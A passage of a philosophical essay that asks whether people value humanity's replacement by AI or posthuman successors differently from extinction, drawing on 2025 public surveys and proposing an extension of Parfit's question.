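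Successors would affect these reasons differently. Good successors might continue much of human progress, and a slow replacement might cause no pain. It is harder to say whether we could fulfil a duty to future generations by making sure the next generation wasn't human. We can't learn from the surveys what participants would think of replacement, because Coleman and colleagues asked about human extinction, not replacement. In one survey, they defined extinction as a state in which no human being will ever live again.

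Public surveys from 2025 and 2026 seem to include no direct questions about replacement by AI or posthumans. The closest questions are about harm. The Future of Life Institute (2025) commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn. According to its *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, two-thirds worried that advanced AI would probably cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. A person could share this worry and still welcome good successors, or reject all successors even if nobody came to harm.

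Elon University's July 2025 poll of 1,005 American adults is closer to the case of gradual change, because it was about how AI would affect human abilities by 2035. Respondents were much more negative than a group of experts about the effects on curiosity, creativity and decision-making. This suggests that people care about keeping some of their abilities, but ten years of using AI is a much smaller change than becoming another kind of being.

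To test the argument directly, researchers could extend Parfit's question by asking participants to compare extinction without successors, replacement by beings who live well in ways we understand, and replacement by beings whose lives nobody can explain to us. If people judged the last two about the same, comprehension would matter less to them than the argument supposes. If they judged all three about the same, they would probably be thinking of the people who die, or of the species itself.
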